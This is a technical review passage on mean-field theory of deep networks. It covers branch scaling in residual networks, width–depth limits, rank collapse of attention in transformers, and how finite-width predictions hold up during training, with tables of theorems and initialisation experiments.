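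For ReLU with σ_w² = 1, each layer multiplies the signal size q by 1 + γ²/2. At γ = 1, q grows by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100 layers. At γ = 1/√L, the total growth factor stays below e^(1/2), about 1.65, at every depth. As the depth increases, q grows without bound if γ shrinks more slowly than 1/√L, and the layers have no effect in the limit if γ shrinks faster.

The same scaling keeps finite-width errors small. In a linear residual network with σ_w² = 1 and small γ, each layer multiplies the signal size by a random factor with relative variance of about 4γ²/n. After L layers, the relative variance of the signal size is about 4γ²L/n, which is 4/n at any depth if γ = 1/√L. With 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons, this is about 0.004, so the signal size varies by about 6 per cent between networks. In the corresponding network without skip connections, the relative variance is 6.4.

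### Fixed width and unlimited depth

Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, fixes the width, sets γ = 1/√L and lets the depth grow. The signal then performs a random walk with many small steps. For σ_w² = 1 and any Lipschitz activation function, Hayou proves that the pre-activations converge in distribution to a diffusion, the solution of

dz = (|φ(z)|/√n) dB,

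where B is an n-dimensional Brownian motion and the time t = ℓ/L runs from 0 to 1. If one averages a Lipschitz function of the pre-activations over networks, the error is of order 1/√L.

All n neurons share the step size |φ(z)|/√n, which depends on the path so far, so the limit need not be Gaussian. The limit also depends on the activation function. With a single ReLU neuron and a positive starting value, the output is log-normal. Hayou also constructs an activation function for which a transform of the output follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards zero.

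In wider ReLU networks, the logarithm of |φ(z)| changes on average by

1/(4(1 − 2^(−n))) − 1/n

between the first layer and the last, provided that at least one neuron is active at the start. This is −0.5 for one neuron, −0.05 for three and 0.02 for four, and it approaches 0.25 in wide networks. Hayou also proves that in the infinite-depth limit the neurons almost never all become inactive later on, whereas in a plain ReLU network of unlimited depth they eventually do.

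If the width then also goes to infinity, the shared step size converges to its expected value, and the neurons become independent and Gaussian, with the same variance as when the width goes to infinity first.

### When the order of the limits does not matter

Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, prove that the ratio of depth to width does not matter either. For ReLU, Gaussian weights and γ = 1/√L, the 1-Wasserstein distance between a neuron's distribution and its Gaussian limit is at most

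C (1/√n + 1/√L),

where C depends only on the input. The root-mean-square errors of the inner products and correlations obey bounds of the same form. In simulations with 500 layers of 500 neurons, the residual network's outputs were close to Gaussian, while those of a plain ReLU network had heavy tails.

Different inputs also remain distinguishable in this limit. According to Hayou and Yang's equation for the inner products, two perpendicular inputs end with a correlation of about 0.14 in a very deep network. In a plain ReLU network at σ_w² = 2, their correlation would tend to 1 with depth.

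The proof for reservoirs suggests why residual networks do not need contraction. In that proof, each step multiplies an inherited error by at most Λ. In a residual network with γ = 1/√L, the corresponding factor is about 1 + Λ/L per layer, so all L layers together multiply the error by at most e^Λ, or 7.4 for Λ = 2. However, the bound does not describe the effect of adding layers to a given network, because it assumes that deeper networks have weaker branches.

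The 1/√L term in the bound, which measures the distance from an infinitely deep network, is probably too pessimistic. In the ReLU example, the signal size grows by a factor of 1.644 over 50 layers, compared with 1.649 in the infinite-depth limit. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) allows more general branch scales and gives error rates of 1/√n and 1/L for the inner products. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) extends the result to training linear residual networks with gradient clipping.

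The limits do not commute if γ stays constant as the depth grows. In *The Shaped Transformer*, Noci, Li and colleagues (2023) study residual networks with nearly linear ReLU branches, where the skip connection has strength λ and λ² + γ² = 1. With γ constant, the kernel stays random when depth and width grow together and follows the covariance equation of Li, Nica and Roy, with drift and noise variance both proportional to γ². The effective depth is therefore γ²L/n rather than L/n. Setting γ² = 1/L reduces it to 1/n, which goes to zero as the width grows.

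The same scaling helps with gradients. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) proves a bound for an untrained residual network with γ = 1/√L and a smooth activation function. Assuming that the backward weights are independent of the forward ones, as Schoenholz and colleagues do, causes a mean-square error of at most C/n, where C is the same at every depth. Once the forward pass is known, the transposed weight matrix still acts like a new random matrix except along the direction of the layer's activations, which is only one of n directions.

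The order of operations inside the branch matters too. If ReLU comes after the weight matrix, the branch's output is never negative, so contributions add up across layers instead of partly cancelling. Yao and colleagues prove that the signal can then diverge with depth despite the 1/√L scaling. By a rough estimate, the typical pre-activation grows 30-fold in a wide network with 100 layers.

### Choosing the branch scale

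Engineers had found by trial and error that γ between 0.1 and 0.3 works well. Fischer, Dahmen and Helias (2023), in *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets*, explain this for the saturating activation function erf. Their response function measures how much a small change in the size of the input signal changes the signal's size in a later layer. It decays exponentially with depth in plain networks and more slowly in residual ones.

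At the output, the response is largest for an intermediate γ. If γ is too large, the signal grows until erf saturates and differences disappear. If γ is too small, the branches contribute almost nothing. To estimate the optimum, Fischer and colleagues treat erf as linear and require the pre-activations in the last layer to just fill its unsaturated range. For deep networks this gives

γ* ≈ √( ln[(a r² + σ_b²)/(a q(0) + σ_b²)] / (a L) ),  a = σ_w² φ′(0)²,

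where r is the largest typical pre-activation that one allows. With r = 1, σ_w² = 1.25, σ_b² = 0.05 and an initial signal size of 0.05, γ* is about 1.26/√L. That is 0.28 for 20 layers and 0.13 for 100.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that the optimum depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the other settings. The dependence is weak for quantities inside the logarithm, but σ_w² also appears outside it. In the example, doubling the weight variance lowers γ* by 27 per cent, and doubling the depth lowers it by 29 per cent. In practice, however, depth varies far more than weight variance.

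They derive the response function as the leading term of an expansion in 1/n. They also show that differentiating the infinite-width recursion gives the same formula, so the formula does not depend on the width. They do not prove it rigorously, but it agrees with simulations at width 500.

### Why attention stays random

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a sequence of T tokens, such as pieces of text. Each token has its own signal x_t with n components. Fully connected layers act on each token separately, and attention layers mix the tokens. An attention layer first gives each pair of tokens a score,

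a_ts = (W_Q x_t)·(W_K x_s)/√n,

where W_Q and W_K are random matrices known as the query and key weights. It then takes the exponentials of token t's scores and divides them by their sum, which gives positive weights A_ts that add up to 1. This operation is the softmax. The output for token t is Σ_s A_ts W_V x_s, where W_V contains the value weights. Most transformers run several such "heads" in parallel, each with its own matrices.

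Once the scores are fixed, the output is Gaussian with independent neurons, as in a fully connected layer. The covariance between the outputs for tokens t and t′ is

σ_w² Σ_s Σ_s′ A_ts A_t′s′ (x_s·x_s′)/n.

In a fully connected layer, the corresponding covariance is an average over neurons that converges as the width n grows. In an attention layer, it contains the attention weights, which all neurons in a head share. Each attention score is a sum of n products divided by √n rather than n, so it stays random at any width.

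For example, take two perpendicular tokens of signal size 1, and let all three weight matrices have entries of variance 1/n. After one head, a token's signal size is about 0.64 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between networks, however wide the layer is. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) proves that with finitely many heads the limiting output is a heavy-tailed mixture of Gaussians.

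Dividing the scores by n instead removes this randomness. With that scaling, *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* extends its convergence theorem to attention and layer normalisation at fixed depth, if the limiting Gaussians are not degenerate. But if the query and key weights are independent, this scaling also makes the scores tend to zero, so attention just averages all the tokens.

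### Rank collapse

Averaging makes tokens more alike, and repeated averaging can make them identical. This is called rank collapse because the matrix of token signals then has rank one. Suppose 1,024 tokens start perpendicular, the scores have standard deviation 1, and each layer applies only attention and then rescales the signals to size 1. A leading-order calculation for a wide network gives a dissimilarity 1 − c of 0.63 after one layer, 0.001 after two and 10⁻¹² after three. The collapse speeds up because similar tokens have similar scores and therefore receive nearly the same average. Once the dissimilarity is small, each layer cubes it and divides it by the number of tokens, T.

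This agrees with a 2021 theorem by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) reports that the theorem shows networks of attention layers alone collapse at a doubly exponential rate.

Giorlandino and Goldt calculate what happens when both the width and the number of tokens, T, go to infinity. They compare a token's attention weights with the probabilities in the random energy model, a physical system whose states have random energies. For nearly perpendicular tokens of signal size 1, attention spreads over many tokens and the outputs merge when the standard deviation of the attention scores is below √(2 ln T). Above this threshold, a few tokens chosen by the random weights take most of the attention. The outputs then stay distinct, but training becomes unstable, a failure known as entropy collapse.

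For 1,024 tokens the critical value is about 3.7. The usual scaling gives a standard deviation of 1, so it leads to rank collapse. In a finite sequence, Giorlandino and Goldt expect the change to be gradual, starting at about half the critical value. Their simulations with 1,024 tokens and width 512 show the two phases but deviate from the theory near the transition.

Skip connections slow the collapse, and how much depends on where the network normalises the signal. Layer normalisation shifts each token's components to mean zero and rescales them to variance 1. This removes the fluctuations in signal size that build up with depth, but it does not stop signals from aligning. In a plain ReLU network without biases, rescaling a signal does not change its direction in any later layer, so the correlations would be the same with or without rescaling.

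Post-norm transformers normalise the sum of the skip connection and the branch. If both have strength 1 and attention is uniform, Giorlandino and Goldt's update rules imply that c/(1 − c) doubles in every attention layer. Pre-norm transformers normalise only the input to the branch, so the signal on the skip connection keeps growing, each new branch changes it relatively less, and the dissimilarity falls only as 1/ℓ. The values below follow from the same rules for attention layers alone, starting from c = 0.01.

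| Dissimilarity 1 − c after | 10 layers | 20 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 0.088 | 0.00009 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Pre-norm | 0.28 | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| Post-norm with branches scaled by 1/√L | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For complete transformers, which also have fully connected layers, Giorlandino and Goldt likewise predict that collapse happens much later with pre-norm. In an untrained BERT-type model, the measured similarity between tokens of real text closely followed their post-norm prediction. They also predict that subtracting the average value from the attention output prevents collapse.

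Giorlandino and Goldt's theory requires every pair of tokens to have about the same correlation. This condition fails in transformers that generate text, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Early tokens therefore average over few others, so the two researchers expect the collapse only among later tokens.

### Attention with a joint depth and width limit

Noci and colleagues change attention so that depth and width can grow together, much as Li, Nica and Roy did with activation functions. They centre the attention matrix on the identity, so that each token mostly keeps its own signal, and divide the scores by a temperature that grows with the width. They prove that the covariances between tokens then follow a stochastic differential equation. In simulations with 150 layers of width 200, the equation matched the distribution of correlations well, and the tokens did not collapse.

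Their theorem covers a transformer without layer normalisation. Giorlandino and Goldt object that normalisation is needed to prevent entropy collapse, because the critical scale of the query and key weights falls as the signal grows.

### Tokens as interacting particles

If the network rescales every token to length 1 after each layer, the tokens are points on a sphere, and depth acts as time. In *Homogenized Transformers*, Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) study such a system with only attention layers and new random weights in every layer and head. For small steps and many layers, they prove that the tokens approximately follow a stochastic differential equation in which the same noise acts on all of them. The constant in the error bound does not depend on depth, though it may depend on the width and the number of tokens.

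Since Gaussian value weights have mean zero, no average force pulls the tokens together. They cluster anyway. If all pairs start with a positive correlation and attention is close to uniform, Koubbi and colleagues prove that the average correlation u in a wide network nearly follows

du/dt = u(1 − u).

With one head and a step of 1/√L, t reaches about 1 at the last layer, and u/(1 − u) grows by a factor of e. This is the result in the last row of the table, now proved with an error bound at finite width. Averaging over H heads reduces the noise and makes t increase H times more slowly.

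Larger scores slow the clustering. Koubbi and colleagues study the extreme case, with infinitely many tokens spread over the sphere. Assuming that the density of tokens stays smooth and bounded, which they find plausible but do not prove, they show that correlations barely change until t is of order n. The correlation of two tokens then follows Li, Nica and Roy's equation for a linear network, at twice the speed. This is probably because another token lies in almost exactly the direction of each token's query, so attention acts like multiplication by two random matrices.

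Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, keep the query and key weights fixed and draw only the value weights at random, with branches scaled by 1/√L. They prove that two tokens eventually either merge or end up at opposite points of the sphere, with a transition that depends on the width and the softmax temperature. For more than two tokens they have only simulations, in which opposite groups persist. The proof describes what happens as time goes to infinity, but a network with this scaling stops at t = 1. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) instead treats fixed attention weights and random fully connected layers.

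### Which assumptions change

Proofs for residual networks with 1/√L scaling do not need contraction, the assumption that excluded the edge of chaos. They can also do without Gaussian weights, because the sum of many small steps is nearly Gaussian even when the weights are not. Fedorov and colleagues' limit, for example, holds for any bounded, independent value weights with mean zero and a fixed variance. But the branches must have mean zero and a scale that depends on the depth, and the theorems still require new weights in every layer.

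Transformers depart from the fully connected architecture, since attention mixes tokens with weights that depend on the signal. Applying mean-field theory to them therefore requires further assumptions about the attention scores, the heads and the tokens.

| Result | Status | Heads | Width and depth | Tokens | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* | theorem | finitely many | infinite width, one layer | fixed number | not relevant to one layer |
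| *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* | theorem with a rate | one in its main example | large width, fixed depth | fixed number | layer normalisation allowed |
| Noci and colleagues | theorem | one | both infinite, fixed ratio | fixed number | none |
| Giorlandino and Goldt | calculation | one | infinite width, any fixed depth | infinitely many | pre-norm or post-norm |
| Fedorov and colleagues | theorem | one | fixed width, infinite depth | any number for the limit, two for the final state | rescaling after each layer |
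| Koubbi and colleagues | theorem | any number | fixed width for the limit, large width for clustering | any number, infinitely many for slow motion | rescaling after each layer |

None of these theorems covers a complete pre-norm language model whose depth is comparable to its width, with random query, key and value weights, fully connected layers, and attention restricted to earlier tokens.

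## Do the predictions survive training?

The predictions of mean-field theory survive training if the weights barely move, because the untrained network then determines how the output changes at every step. If the weights move enough for the network to learn features, the recursions for signal size and correlation stop applying after the first step, and other infinite-width theories are needed. Several theorems show that finite networks stay close to the predictions of these theories, but most of the error bounds grow exponentially or faster with training time. In experiments with deep, narrow networks, choosing a good point on the edge of chaos raises accuracy a great deal, but correcting that point for finite width makes little difference.

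### What one training step does to the weights

For each training example, gradient descent changes the weight W_ij by an amount proportional to g_i φ(z_j), where g_i is the gradient that reaches neuron i from the later layers and φ(z_j) is the activation of neuron j in the previous layer. Weights that share a neuron therefore change together, in a way that depends on the data. The proofs for random networks hold one layer fixed and treat the weights leading out of it as random and independent of it. This argument fails after a single training step because those weights then depend on the layer's activations.

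Training changes each weight only slightly, but these changes add up in a pre-activation. In a wide network that learns features, with n neurons per layer, a weight starts at about 1/√n and changes by about 1/n, which is 1 per cent of its initial size when n = 10,000. The n original terms in a pre-activation have random signs, so their sum is of order 1. For an input that the network has trained on, the n changes all shift this sum in the same direction, so their total is also of order 1.

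Training also makes the reuse of weights matter again. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient g by the transpose of the weight matrix W, and the next forward pass multiplies the result by W. The product WWᵀg contains the systematic part σ_w²g, whereas independent backward weights would leave only random noise. Yao and colleagues show that in linear networks of fixed depth, this correction persists at infinite width and accumulates in proportion to the number of training steps. The assumption of independent backward weights, which gives the right gradients in an untrained network, therefore fails after one step.

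### When the weights barely move

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, use a number γ (unrelated to the branch scale of the previous section) to control how far the weights move. They divide the sum that forms the output by γn and make the learning rate proportional to γ²n. The output then changes at a rate that does not depend on n or, at first, on γ, while each pre-activation changes by about γ. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) explains that a fixed γ preserves feature learning as the width grows, and that γ → 0 gives the "lazy" limit, in which the hidden layers do not change. In both limits, the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed.

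In the lazy limit, the output is a linear function of the weight changes. For one hidden layer, *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the error of this linear approximation as of the order of the squared distance the weights have moved, divided by √n. In the lazy limit, the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) completely determines training. It is the sum, over all weights, of the derivative of the output at x times the derivative at x′, and it measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. At infinite width, the kernel follows from the mean-field recursion and stays constant during training.

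At finite width, K is random but still nearly constant. With one training example and target y, the output after time t is y(1 − e^(−Kt)), so a small error δK in the kernel changes it by

y t e^(−Kt) δK.

This error grows until t = 1/K and then shrinks to zero. If K is off by 10 per cent, the output is off by at most about 4 per cent of y. On a new input, some error remains after training, because the final prediction is y times the ratio of two random kernel entries. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the corresponding equations for many training examples. Their formula matched the variance across 500 networks, each with 100 hidden ReLU neurons, trained on ten points with γ = 0.05.

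### When the network learns features

With γ fixed, the kernel itself changes. In an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer and one training example, the output f obeys

df/dt = 2√(1 + γ²f²) (y − f).

The factor in front of y − f is the kernel. For y = 1, it grows during training by 0.5 per cent if γ = 0.1, by 41 per cent if γ = 1, and fivefold if γ = 5.

For nonlinear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan start from dynamical mean-field theory. The neurons of a layer become independent copies of one random process, as in recurrent networks, but here the process runs over training time. At finite width, the kernels that determine this process fluctuate by about 1/√n. They calculate the noise that each layer adds and how it spreads through later layers, later training steps and the prediction errors.

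In networks with one hidden layer, feature learning reduces the fluctuations. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 tanh networks of width 256 on a single example. With a larger γ, which strengthens feature learning, the variance of the training error peaked earlier and lower, and predictions on a new input varied less at the end of training. But in a linear network of depth 4, a larger γ raised the peak. High learning rates, which make the kernel oscillate around 2 divided by the learning rate, did not amplify the fluctuations in their one-hidden-layer example.

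The theory is a calculation with a physicist's level of rigour, and it has practical limits. In a linear example with P unrelated training points and width n, the variance of the training error is of order P/n, so the expansion breaks down once P is comparable to n. Most data sets are far larger than that. The general equations also need a matrix with about T⁴P⁴ entries for T time steps, which is a trillion entries for 100 steps and ten training points.

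### Two theorems for deep networks

Nguyen and Pham (2023), in *A rigorous framework for the mean field limit of multilayer neural networks*, prove that wide networks of any fixed depth follow a system of differential equations during training, and they bound the width required. To compare networks of different widths, they give each neuron a fixed random label and treat each weight as a function of time and of the labels of the two neurons it connects.

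Their limit is a different "mean-field" theory from the one for signal propagation. They divide each sum over neurons by n instead of √n, which makes the weight variance σ_w² of order 1/n. If the weights have mean zero, the random part of a pre-activation then vanishes as the network widens, and there is no edge of chaos. The limit also degenerates if the initial weights are independent and the network has at least four layers. Every neuron in a middle layer receives the same average, so if the initial biases are equal, all the weights of that layer move by the same amount, as if the layer had one trainable parameter. Nguyen and Pham avoid this by starting from specially correlated weights, which few practitioners use.

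The 2020 preprint of *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* assumes bounded activations, a bounded derivative of the loss and Lipschitz conditions on each layer. Under these assumptions, the bound on the size of the weights grows like a power of the training time, and the exponent doubles with every layer. With ten layers of weights, the exponent for the first layer is 512. The rate at which two nearby solutions can separate depends on a power of this bound, so the error estimate grows faster than exponentially with training time.

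In 2021, Yang and Edward Hu extended the Tensor Programs theorem to training for weights of the usual size, but only for a fixed number of steps and again without a convergence rate.

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, do obtain a rate, for residual networks with L blocks. Each block reads a signal of embedding dimension D, passes it through M hidden neurons and adds the result, divided by ML, to the signal. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the error in the outputs and in the hidden signals is, with high probability, at most a constant times

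1/L + √(D/(ML)) + 1/√D.

The activation function must have five bounded derivatives, which allows tanh and linear functions but not ReLU. The loss must have a Lipschitz gradient, training must clip some of the quantities in the gradient, and neither D nor log L may exceed a constant times M. The weights need not be Gaussian.

The middle term arises because an untrained block adds random noise of size √(D/M)/L to each component of the signal, and the noise from L independent blocks adds up to √(D/(ML)). This noise vanishes in the limit, so an untrained network passes its input on unchanged, and any change to the signal across layers comes from training. As in Nguyen and Pham's theorem, the limit contains no signal propagation through random layers.

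Chaintron and colleagues tested the formula on tanh networks with 50 blocks, after 15 training steps on ten random examples. The error in the hidden signals followed the bound closely, with coefficients of 0.8 and 2.5 for the last two terms. For M = D = 1,000, this gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.14 per component of the signal. Increasing M and D together without limit would reduce it only to 0.11, because the middle term depends on the ratio D/M. With the best shape for a given number of parameters P, the bound falls like P^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. The error in the outputs was smaller than the bound, and they conjecture that it falls like P^(−1/5).

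### How the error grows with training time

The constant in that theorem grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps and with the number of training examples. As in the reservoir proof without contraction, each step may enlarge the errors from earlier steps. If the errors can grow exponentially at rate 1, a bound at t = 20 contains the factor e²⁰, or about 500 million.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, remove this growth for networks with one hidden layer, without assuming contraction. They pair each neuron with one that starts from the same weights but moves as it would at infinite width. The difference between the two grows where the neuron's landscape is not convex, shrinks through the interaction between neurons, and receives new noise of order 1/√n. The growth rate is at most proportional to the prediction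 error, so it fades as the network fits the data. The total amplification is then at most exponential in

S = ∫ √(loss at time t) dt,

which is finite if the loss of the infinite network falls faster than 1/t². If it falls like t^(−c) with c > 2, the squared error in the output is of order n^(−c/6), or 1/n once c reaches 6, at all times. Residual networks with weak branches avoid contraction in a similar way, since there too the amplification factors have a bounded product.

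| Result | Status | Error from finite size | Growth with training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and Pehlevan, γ → 0 | calculation | 1/√n | on a single training example, rises and then vanishes; on new inputs, remains |
| Bordelon and Pehlevan, γ fixed | calculation | 1/√n | solved numerically; depends on γ and depth |
| Nguyen and Pham | theorem | explicit bound on the width | stability estimate grows faster than exponentially |
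| Glasgow and Bruna | theorem, one hidden layer | squared error n^(−min(1, c/6)) | none, if the loss falls faster than 1/t² |
| Chaintron and colleagues | theorem, residual networks | 1/L + √(D/(ML)) + 1/√D | constant grows faster than exponentially |

The actual errors may grow far less than the bounds allow. In Zhang and Hayou's linear residual networks, the width error fell like 1/√n as the width n increased, and this held throughout training. After the first few steps, the depth error fell roughly like 1/L as the depth L increased, faster than the 1/√L rate they prove.

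### Does the finite-width correction matter in practice?

Caesar trained tanh networks with 96 hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST for two epochs, without skip connections or normalisation. Caesar trained 100 networks with each initialisation rule, using a learning rate chosen for each rule in a pilot run. LeCun's rule, a common default, sets σ_w² = 1 without biases. Two other rules are designed to give a signal size of about 0.14, one on the mean-field edge of chaos and the other on the edge for width 64. These two also use smaller weights in the first layer so that the signal starts at its steady size.

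| Initialisation | σ_w² | Mean test accuracy | Networks that reached 85% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's rule | 1 | 0.713 ± 0.021 | 10 |
| Variance that preserves the typical norm | 1.016 | 0.744 ± 0.019 | 18 |
| Mean-field edge of chaos | 1.244 | 0.893 ± 0.010 | 88 |
| Full finite-width rule | 1.311 | 0.903 ± 0.006 | 91 |

The difference between the last two rules, 0.009 ± 0.012, is not significant. On the mean-field edge, the typical squared gradient shrinks about sixfold over the 96 layers, but this evidently doesn't prevent training. With 32 layers, Caesar compared 1,000 pairs of networks and found the same accuracy to within 0.0002. But the finite-width rule reached 85 per cent training accuracy in 4 per cent fewer steps, and in 11 per cent fewer at width 32. With 96 layers of 32 neurons, both rules did poorly, at 0.68 and 0.66.

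In a search for the best σ_w² on a second data set, Fashion-MNIST, the best values without biases were 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the predicted 1.31 and well above the mean-field value of 1. This seems to support the finite-width edge, but a larger variance also gives a larger steady signal, so the search does not isolate the effect of the shift in the edge. Part of the gain over LeCun's rule is also unrelated to signal propagation. Smaller first-layer weights change more, relative to their size, in each training step, and this alone raised accuracy from 0.827 to 0.846 in a separate test with 96 layers.

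Finite width can matter even if the correction to σ_w² does not. On the mean-field edge, random orthogonal weights reached 0.955 on MNIST instead of 0.893, although the mean-field recursion is the same in both cases. Orthogonal matrices cause smaller fluctuations from layer to layer, but they also stretch all directions equally, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from each property. Bordelon and Pehlevan's narrower convolutional networks learned CIFAR-10 more slowly, even when the outputs of eight networks were averaged. The slowdown was proportional to 1/n for wide networks, with higher-order effects below about 100 channels.

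### Why the edge of chaos is not enough

LeCun's rule also lies on the mean-field edge of chaos, at the end point where the steady signal size is zero. Its poor result agrees with Tamai and colleagues' argument that criticality is necessary but not sufficient for a deep network to generalise well. The product κL must also be in the right range, where κ is the curvature coefficient that makes inputs more similar on the edge.

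Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel at infinite width, so it is a calculation for lazy training. The kernel is a sum over layers. Each layer contributes the inner product of the two signals there, multiplied by the slopes of the correlation map in all later layers. For two identical inputs, every slope is 1 and the sum is about q*L. For different inputs, the slope is 1 − 2κε, where ε is their dissimilarity in that layer. Inserting the decay law for ε gives, to leading order in a deep network,

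K(x, x′)/K(x, x) ≈ [(1 + u)³ − 1] / [3u(1 + u)²],  u = κ ε(0) L.

This ratio falls from 1 at small u to 1/3 at large u. If κL is too small, all entries of the kernel are nearly equal, so the network learns the average of the targets quickly and the differences between them very slowly. If κL is too large, the ratio is 1/3 for every pair of different inputs. The network can then fit its training data, but its prediction for a new input hardly depends on that input.

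In the worked tanh example with 100 layers, the ratio is about 0.82 for inputs with an initial dissimilarity of 0.01 and 0.34 for a dissimilarity of 0.5. After 1,000 layers the ratios are 0.46 and 0.33, and the kernel has lost most of its information about similarity. Tamai and colleagues suggest that u should be at least about 0.1 for the most dissimilar pair of inputs in a data set and at most about 10 for the most similar pair, so that the ratios don't all lie near 1 or all near 1/3. They call the resulting range for κL rather loose.

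In Caesar's experiments, information about the similarity of inputs began to fall at κL ≈ 2 in untrained networks, and trained networks were most accurate at or somewhat below that value. The steady signal size should therefore shrink with depth, to about 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96. In a small scan with 96 layers of 64 neurons, raising κL far above 2 reduced accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.36.

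Width sets a separate limit. Tamai and colleagues estimate that a network follows the infinite-width theory only if its width n is at least μL, where μ is the coefficient of the extra decay at finite width, about 0.66 in the worked example. In their simulations, μ rises with κ. A more strongly nonlinear network therefore reaches a given κL with fewer layers but needs more neurons in each.
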